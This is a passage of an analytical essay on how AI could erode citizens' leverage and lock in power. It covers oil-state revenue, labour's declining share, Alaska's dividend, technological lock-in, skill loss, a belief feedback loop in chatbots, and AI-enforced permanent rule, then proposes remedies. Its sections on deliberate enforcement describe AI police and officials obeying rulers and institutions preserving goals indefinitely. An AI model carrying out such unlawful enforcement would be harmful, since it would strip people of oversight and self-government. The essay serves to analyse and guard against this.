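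The critics are right that the study does not show an oligarchy. But if people on middle incomes often get what they want because richer people want it too, which Gilens and Page call "democracy by coincidence", they can rely on this only while the two groups' interests overlap. AI could reduce that overlap. Someone living on income from AI shares and someone living on a state benefit would want very different things from a government budget.

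The study also covers a period when nearly every working-age American's labour was valuable. If leverage gave people in the middle little control over particular policies even then, its main effect may be to stop governments from treating them very badly, and losing that protection would still be a serious loss.

### Where AI would differ from oil

A government that relied on AI profits would be funded much like an oil state. No large democracy is close to this. In the United States, individual income and payroll taxes, which fall mainly on pay, brought in about 84% of federal revenue in 2024, and corporate income tax about 11%, according to the Congressional Budget Office.

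The history of oil suggests that citizens' influence depends partly on who receives the profits. If AI profits stayed with companies, as most oil profits did before the 1970s, the government would still need other taxpayers, or it would come to need the companies. If the government took most of the profits, perhaps to support people who had lost their jobs, it could ignore everyone else. AI companies can move some of their profits or computers abroad, but nobody can move an oil field, so a government might find AI revenue less dependable than oil revenue.

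The bigger difference is that oil states still need people to run the oil industry, police the streets and staff the ministries. Ross cites research showing that Iran's monarchy spent much of its oil money on the military. But in late 1978 strikes by oil workers cut production to a fraction of its normal level, and in February 1979 the army declared itself neutral and the monarchy fell. If the oil fields and security forces had been automated, neither the workers nor the soldiers could have brought it down.

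The evidence from oil may therefore understate the danger in existing dictatorships. It gives much less reason to expect an old democracy to collapse because its revenue comes from AI, and we can't infer from it what would happen if that democracy also automated its police and officials. The democracy scores in these studies measure elections and formal limits on rulers, so a country could keep a perfect score even if its voters stopped affecting policy. In *AI's Real Dangers for Democracy*, Jackson and Woolley (2025) predict that AI could concentrate wealth and power while preserving only the façade of democracy.

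### Labour's share of income so far

Labour's share is the part of national income that people receive for working, and the rest goes to owners of capital. The International Labour Organization put it at 52.4% worldwide in 2024, down 1.6 percentage points since 2004. In US businesses outside farming, the share was 53.8% in the third quarter of 2025, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, the lowest since its records began in 1947. Definitions vary, so neither figure is directly comparable with the 60% that Kulveit and colleagues cite.

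Generative AI can't have caused most of this decline, because the American share began falling around 2000. Economists also blame older forms of automation, foreign competition and the growth of very large companies that need few workers for each dollar of sales.

There is some evidence that AI contributes to a decline in labour's share, the portion of income that goes to workers. Antonio Minniti, Klaus Prettner and Francesco Venturini, in *AI innovation and the labor share in European regions* (2025), found that each doubling of a region's AI innovation was associated with a fall of 0.5% to 1.6% in labour's share. A share of 60% would drop to between 59.7% and 59.0%. Their data go back to 2000 and mostly reflect older kinds of AI.

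Labour's share of national income is also an imperfect measure of workers' leverage. Workers could have a lot of leverage with a 30% share if they were able to shut down the power grid, and little with a 60% share if any one of them was easy to replace.

### Shares, dividends and constitutions

The usual proposal for people who can no longer earn a living is to make them owners. Governments could give every citizen shares in AI companies or pay everyone a dividend from a public fund. Alaska's voters created a similar fund for oil revenue by constitutional amendment in 1976, and the state has paid residents a yearly dividend from it since 1982.

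In 2016, when oil revenue was low, Alaska's governor cut the dividend paid to residents roughly in half, to $1,022. The state's supreme court upheld the cut the next year. The state constitution protects the money in the fund, but the dividend depends on the legislature's annual budget. Alaskans lost about $1,000 each even though they still had the vote and the state still needed their work.

Shares that people hold in their own names would be harder for a government to take away than a dividend, because it would have to seize them openly from millions of voters. But legal ownership alone doesn't guarantee that people would keep their shares. Foreign oil companies had contracts, lawyers and powerful home governments, and they still lost most of their assets in the 1970s when oil-producing countries nationalized them.

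A constitution could guarantee votes, a basic income or a share of AI profits. In *The Endurance of National Constitutions* (2009), Zachary Elkins, Tom Ginsburg and James Melton found that national constitutions have lasted 19 years on average. The political scientist Barry Weingast has argued that constitutional limits hold when citizens agree on what counts as a violation and are ready to resist it together. On his account, a guarantee depends on citizens having some leverage, and people who could no longer strike or refuse to serve would have less of it.

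These remedies would still be worth adopting early, while voters can punish a government that goes back on them. Widely held shares would give many people money for lawyers, newspapers and campaigns, and Norway's experience suggests that rules already in place can survive a large change in how the state is funded. But if AI systems did the work of police and officials, the guarantees would hold only as long as those systems refused unlawful orders.

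## Whether the loss could be reversed

After Alaska's governor cut the oil dividend in 2016, residents who wanted it back could vote for candidates who promised to restore it. People who had lost influence over AI-run institutions might be unable to regain it even if most of them wanted to. At the benefits agency, lock-in could have four causes.

| What blocks reversal | How it would look at the benefits agency |
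|---|---|
| **Cost** | The legislature wants caseworkers back, but the tax office and the banks now deal only with AI agents |
| **Lost skill** | The money is there, but too few people know how to decide a claim |
| **Shared belief** | Hardly anyone asks for a change, because everyone has heard the same case for the agents and nobody hears the case against them |
| **Deliberate enforcement** | People want a change and could run the agency themselves, but somebody with power stops them |

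Older technologies have become locked in many times because replacing them was too expensive or people had lost the skills to work without them. The evidence that AI could lock in beliefs is tentative, and permanent enforcement by AI is only a prediction.

People would have reversed the loss if they could again find out how the agency works and change it. They wouldn't have to rebuild the old agency or hire caseworkers. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that even recovery from the collapse of civilisation need not reproduce today's institutions.

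### Cost

*Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events*, by the economist W. Brian Arthur (1989), shows how an economy can get stuck with a technology through a series of sensible individual choices. His model depends on *increasing returns*, meaning that a technology becomes more useful to new users as more people adopt it. An early version, *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (Arthur, 1983), describes an island where cars have just arrived and drivers may use either side of the road. By chance, more of them start on one side, others join them, and soon everyone drives there. Nobody could have predicted which side drivers would settle on, and it need not be the better one.

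A simple numerical example from the economic historian Douglas Puffert's *Path Dependence* also applies to government agencies choosing between two AI systems, A and B. Half the agencies prefer A and half prefer B. If nobody else uses either system, an agency gets 10 points from its favourite and 8 from the other. Every ten earlier adopters of a system add one point to its value. Suppose 50 agencies happen to have chosen A and 20 have chosen B, and the next agency prefers B. It would get 13 points from A and only 12 from B, so it chooses A, as will every later agency.

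Agencies can all end up with the worse of two systems if each chooses the one worth more to it at the time. Suppose system A is worth 10 points to its first user and gains one point with every ten adopters, while system B starts at 4 points and gains three. The first agency chooses A, and so does every agency after it. After 90 agencies have adopted A, it is worth 19 points to the next one. B would have been worth 31 if they had all chosen it, but it is still worth only 4. A small subsidy for B would not change the next agency's choice, because B would need more than 15 extra points to beat A.

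AI agents that must work with other institutions' agents would have strongly increasing returns, becoming more useful as more institutions adopted them. If the legislature ordered the benefits agency to bring back caseworkers, the caseworkers would need to check wages with a tax office whose agent expects an answer within seconds, and with a bank where nobody answers the phone. The agency could pay for software to translate between the caseworkers and everyone else's agents, on top of paying the caseworkers. The agency, the tax office, the banks and the employers might all prefer to go back to using people together, but none of them would want to do it alone. Railways have a similar problem with track width. According to Puffert, more than half of the world's routes use a width that George Stephenson took over from horse-drawn coal carts, although most engineers have favoured a wider one.

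The economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis object that people can avoid or escape a bad outcome if they can see it coming and coordinate. For example, the owner of system B could sell it below cost at first and make the money back later. Puffert replies that people often can't tell early on which technology will turn out better. Sweden's switch to driving on the right shows that coordination can work even very late. Its neighbours already drove on the right, but about 83% of Swedish voters rejected the change in a 1955 referendum. The government went ahead anyway, and the whole country switched early on 3 September 1967.

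Governments could probably replace one AI system with another more easily than Sweden switched to driving on the right, since AI agents could translate between the old and new systems during the change. Replacing AI with people would be much harder, because every institution would need to find staff at the same time.

### Lost skill

Suppose the benefits agency keeps its 1,000 trained caseworkers in reserve when the AI agents take over, and would need 600 of them to run by hand. If 10% leave every year and it trains nobody, 656 remain after four years and 590 after five. From then on, the agency could no longer run by hand, but nobody would notice until it tried. The figures are illustrative, and the example assumes that people who never decide a claim stay good at it, which the experiments on skill loss have not settled.

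Training 60 people a year would keep the reserve at 600 for good. Even without that, a smaller group could rebuild it by teaching others. If everyone in the reserve trained one newcomer a year and 10% still left each year, 200 people would grow to more than 600 in two years. Rebuilding from the 20 people who independently check the agents' decisions would take six years, and the agents would have to keep working in the meantime. If no one remained, newcomers would have to work out the job from the statute and old files.

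The US Navy stopped teaching officers to navigate by the stars in the 2000s because satellite navigation was easier and more accurate. It brought the training back around 2015, partly because it feared an enemy could jam the satellite signals. Recovering the skill was fairly easy because the US Merchant Marine Academy had never stopped teaching it. If every agency replaced its caseworkers with AI at about the same time, there would be no agency left to relearn the work from.

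*Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance* (Sahoo, 2026) explains why an institution might not train even 60 people a year. Each crisis takes money and experienced staff away from long-term work. Handing more decisions to AI then seems sensible, but it leaves fewer people able to take them back. In Sahoo's simulation, human capacity falls past the point of no return in 15 to 20 years. Adding ways to contest decisions and guaranteeing a minimum of attention for important problems delays this to 25 to 35 years but doesn't prevent it. These figures depend on one researcher's modelling assumptions and aren't a forecast.

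Training also requires somebody who knows what to teach. In *The Hidden Costs of Automated Thinking* (2019), the legal scholar Jonathan Zittrain uses the term *intellectual debt* for the understanding people lack when they rely on answers that work without anyone knowing why. Relying on such answers can be reasonable, as it often is in medicine. But people need the missing understanding when an answer stops working or when they want to change it.

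Zittrain worries most about what happens when many such systems interact. In 2011, two booksellers on Amazon used pricing software for the same book about flies. One program set its price slightly below the other's, and the other set its price about 27% above the first's, so both prices rose until the book cost more than $23 million. The biologist Michael Eisen was able to work out both rules from the prices because they were simple, unlike the rules inside a trained model.

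After a long break, American nuclear engineers tried to resume making Fogbank, a secret material in some of the country's warheads, without fully understanding why the old process had worked. The Government Accountability Office reported in 2009 that the agency in charge had kept few records from the 1980s and that almost all the experts had left. Engineers rebuilt the process, but the product did not work properly. Los Alamos National Laboratory later explained that the original ingredients had contained an essential impurity, which modern cleaning methods removed. The original workers had not known that the impurity mattered, so even complete notes might have left it out.

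The benefits agents could build up a similar debt in disputes about "good cause" for leaving a job. They might learn to recognise genuine cases from patterns that nobody has described. New caseworkers could learn the statute but would not learn those patterns, and would probably make more mistakes than the agents for several years. A minister who replaced the agents with caseworkers would have to defend making the service worse, at least at first.

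### Shared belief

People who had the means to change a system and knew how to run it might still never consider changing it. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) suggests that AI could entrench beliefs through a feedback loop. A language model learns people's beliefs from their writing, repeats those beliefs to its users, and later learns from what those users write. Users take the model's agreement as independent confirmation, although its output is partly based on what they wrote.

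Their mathematical model has one AI system and a group of people who are all trying to estimate the same unknown number. Each person makes measurements, tells the AI her current estimate, and hears back its summary of everyone's estimates. What happens depends on this product:

number of people × weight the AI gives each person × weight each person gives the AI

A weight of 1 means trusting someone else's estimate as much as one's own. If the product is below 1, the echoes fade and everyone eventually finds the right number. If it is above 1, the echoes grow faster than new measurements can correct them, and the group becomes increasingly confident in a wrong answer. With 100 people and both weights at 5%, the product is 100 × 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25. With both at 20%, it is 4.

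By this formula, a large population would get stuck even if everyone's trust were very low. Qiu and colleagues caution that people tend to give an opinion less weight when it comes from a larger group. The result also requires that nobody allows for the AI echoing users' own views back to them. A user who knew that the AI had learned from people like her could discount its agreement.

The team then simulated the loop with 100 artificial people, all played by the small language model GPT-4.1-Nano. The same model played an authority that read everyone's opinions and announced a summary, after which the artificial people revised their views. One of the four topics was whether the American judge Ruth Bader Ginsburg had failed her own ideals by not retiring when she was ill. Opinions on this were divided at first, but after 200 rounds nearly all were clustered near one end of the scale. The other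 three topics also ended near an extreme. This shows what language models do when told to trust an authority. Real people also talk to one another and come across new facts, which the simulation left out.

For evidence from real users, Qiu and colleagues analyzed WildChat, a collection of 837,989 conversations that 167,062 people had with ChatGPT models over a year. They measured how varied the ideas in people's own messages were, mainly on morality, politics and religion, and checked whether the trend changed when the site switched to a newer version of a model.

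The results were mixed. Variety on these subjects fell over time among people using GPT-4 but rose among people using GPT-3.5. By the main measure, the trend turned downwards after each of the three updates the team could examine, which fits the hypothesis. In a further analysis of the most active 1% of users, which controlled for who they were, all six measures indicated a loss of variety after updates, but only two of these results were statistically significant, and the result for the main measure was not.

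The researchers call this early evidence and say they don't know why variety fell after the updates. Messages to a chatbot also show what people use it for, which may differ from what they believe. If thousands of students ask a new model for help with the same essay, the messages become less varied even though nobody has changed their mind. A loss of variety also differs from lock-in, in which people keep a belief even when the evidence turns against it. The study is a reason to watch for this kind of lock-in, but it does not show that it is happening.

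It would also be hard to recognise at the benefits agency, because an opinion poll would give the same result in two different cases. Citizens might keep the agents because they have heard the arguments against them and are still satisfied, which would be an ordinary political choice. Or they might keep them because every AI adviser repeats that human caseworkers were slow and unfair, and nobody remembers the caseworkers well enough to disagree.

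### Deliberate enforcement

In *AGI and Lock-in* (2022), Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman ask whether an institution could pursue the same goals for millions of years. Past rulers had no chance of this, because they died, their heirs disagreed with them, and later generations reinterpreted their instructions. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, means AI that can do nearly all the thinking work that people do. The three authors argue that AGI would remove these limits, provided that developers can reliably give it the goals they intend. Their argument has three steps:

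1. **Preserving the goals.** Founders could store an AI system that understands exactly what they wanted, and later generations could ask it about cases nobody had foreseen. Computers can copy it without any loss, and copies in different places can correct one another.
2. **Carrying them out faithfully.** AI systems would do the institution's work, including policing and defence. Their goals might drift as they learned, so the stored original would check them regularly.
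3. **Surviving disruption.** The institution would also have to withstand disasters, rebellion and attack. Finnveden and his co-authors think it could do so if most of the world's economic and military powers agreed to set it up and gave it the means to defend itself.

The first step is the easiest to defend. Suppose each of three copies has a 1% chance of damage in a year, and once a year the institution repairs any copy that differs from the other two. The chance that two or more are damaged in the same year is about 1 in 3,400, and more copies would make it far smaller. But this holds only if no single event damages several copies, and copying also preserves any mistakes in the original.

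In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), the philosopher William MacAskill describes other ways a distribution of power could become permanent. He imagines Stalin surviving as software and filling the Politburo, the police and the army with copies of himself. Rulers might also be able to design the next generation, most of which would probably be AI, to agree with them, so they would not need to spy on anyone. Even without a single ruler, the division of power could become permanent if new technology made every country's territory much easier to defend than to attack.

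MacAskill mostly avoids the term "lock-in" because it suggests that nobody *could* change the situation. A dictator who could change course at any time but never wants to would have much the same effect. He prefers "persistent path-dependence", meaning that events that could have gone differently affect the future for as long as civilisation lasts. He estimates that the variance in how good the future might be will shrink by about a third this century, mostly for reasons other than human extinction or an AI takeover. This is his personal judgement, and he does not show how he reached it.

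Rulers would not need permanent control at the start. MacAskill describes a government that can secure its power for ten years, uses those years to secure the next 20, and uses those to secure another 40. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity". Whether it works depends on how quickly the danger to the government shrinks. If it had a 10% chance of falling in every period, it would have only a 48% chance of surviving the first seven, which add up to 1,270 years, and it would fall eventually. If the risk halved each time, from 10% to 5% to 2.5% and so on, the chance of surviving *forever* would be about 81%. (The percentages are invented.)

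### Why such rule might not last

Many regimes that claimed to be permanent have fallen. The Nazis' thousand-year Reich lasted 12 years. The Soviet Union lasted 69, and its end surprised most of the people who studied it. MacAskill answers that past change does not guarantee future change. He compares history to a roulette ball, which moves unpredictably until it settles in a slot. The comparison illustrates his point but is not evidence that history will settle. To support that idea, he relies on the claim that technology will remove what brought earlier regimes down.

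**Rivals.** Japan's shoguns kept the country largely closed to foreigners for more than 200 years, until American warships arrived in 1853 and forced them to open it. A government with no rivals would not face this kind of outside pressure, but it would first have to defeat or absorb every rival. Countries that feared such a government would have a strong reason to stop it while they still could.

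An institution that follows its founders' goals exactly may deal badly with situations they did not foresee. Better forecasts from AI could reduce these mistakes, but only if the rulers listened to them. A commenter on Forethought's *Is there anything we can do to make the longterm future go better*, a summary of MacAskill's argument, thought that designing new beings and rewriting one's own mind would make societies less stable. That seems right where many groups experiment freely, but less so under a single ruler who allows only designs that have passed his tests.

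Powerful people sometimes dismantle their own systems. Francisco Franco, the dictator of Spain, chose Juan Carlos as his successor, supervised his education, and said in 1969 that everything was "tied up and well tied up". After Franco died in 1975, Juan Carlos supported a move to democracy, and Spain held free elections in June 1977. Franco had no way to find out what his heir really wanted. A future dictator might be able to find out if AI systems could be his heirs and researchers learned to read their goals reliably. A dictator who lived indefinitely could still change his mind, although MacAskill fears that he would hear few opposing arguments.

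All of these regimes depended on human soldiers, officials and heirs, so their failures are weak evidence about a regime that doesn't depend on people. But no institution has ever run on the AI systems that the argument for permanence requires, so there is no direct evidence for that argument either. Holden Karnofsky, who has argued that this may be the most important century in history, says in Cold Takes' *Weak point in “most important century”* that his treatment of lock-in was "pretty hand-wavy".

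Claims that enforcement could last millions of years are therefore very speculative, but it could do great harm in far less time. The Kim family has ruled North Korea since 1948 without advanced AI, and most North Koreans have never lived under anyone else.

### Remedies that keep a way back

Four measures could make it easier to take decisions back from AI. They work against different obstacles.

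| Remedy | Where it helps most | Where it helps little |
|---|---|---|
| **Expiry dates on powers given to AI** | Shared belief, because somebody has to argue for renewal | Lost skill: a legislature cannot refuse renewal if nobody else can do the work |
| **Exercises in running without AI** | Lost skill, and finding hidden costs | Enforcement |
| **Interchangeable suppliers** | The cost of leaving one supplier | The cost of replacing AI with people |
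| **Archives of reasons** | Lost skill and shared belief | Answers that nobody could explain in the first place |

Legislatures often renew expiring powers without much resistance. The US Congress gave 16 surveillance powers in the 2001 Patriot Act an expiry date, and in 2006 it made 14 of them permanent. An expiry date on the benefits agents' authority would be a stronger safeguard if the agency had to show at each renewal that it could manage without the agents.

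The agency could show this by switching off the agents for one small district for two weeks a year. If the district had 200 claims a day, the 20 people who check the agents' decisions could handle them. They would practise whole cases and discover problems that a count of trained staff would not reveal, such as a bank that no longer answers the phone. The district's claimants might wait longer and suffer more errors, so the agency should choose a different district each year and correct any mistakes quickly. Sahoo proposes protecting the budgets for such long-term work in the constitution and requiring people to deliberate on the most important decisions, and accepts that both would be wasteful by ordinary standards.

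Making suppliers interchangeable works best if governments do it early. In the example where B is the better system but everyone chooses A, a government could have asked the first 50 agencies to use B and the next 40 to use A. B would then have been worth 19 points to a new agency and A only 14, so later agencies would have chosen B without being asked. The government would not have needed to know in advance which system was better, because it would have found out by keeping both in use. Suppliers would also have had to use common formats for records and messages, or an agency could not have moved its cases from one supplier to another.

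An archive could record why the agency gave a task to AI, which alternatives it rejected, and how its caseworkers used to handle difficult cases. It could not explain a trained model's judgement, and as Fogbank shows, people may not know which part of their job matters. Recordings of caseworkers handling real claims would preserve more than their written instructions do. Researchers could also compare later opinions with collections of what people wrote before they used chatbots, which could help detect the feedback loop that Qiu and colleagues describe.

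These measures would do little against rulers who already had loyal AI police, because those rulers could cancel the exercises and delete the archive. People would have to stop such policing before it began, using the same safeguards that make it harder for a small group to take control.

### What should be hard to reverse

A political order that is easy to change can also easily lose its protections, and the people who change it can make their own decisions hard to reverse. In 2010 Viktor Orbán's Fidesz party and its ally won about 53% of the vote in Hungary and two thirds of the seats in parliament, enough to change any part of the constitution. They replaced it the next year and put many of their policies into laws that only a two-thirds majority could amend.

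West Germany's founders had tried to prevent something similar. Their 1949 constitution, which is still in force, forbids any amendment that would abolish democracy or the protection of human dignity. This is deliberate lock-in, meant to keep later choices open. MacAskill notes that people who fear a future fascist takeover may think it reckless to leave their own values unprotected, but fascists could reason the same way about democrats.

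A government could let an ordinary vote in the legislature take powers away from the benefits agency's AI agents, but require a much larger majority to abolish appeals or the independent tribunal. For some rules, it would be hard to decide which majority to require. A constitutional right to a human decision-maker would protect the cleaner from a minister who wanted to save money. But thirty years later, it might force her to accept a slower and less accurate decision than the agents could make, and the right would be just as hard to repeal.
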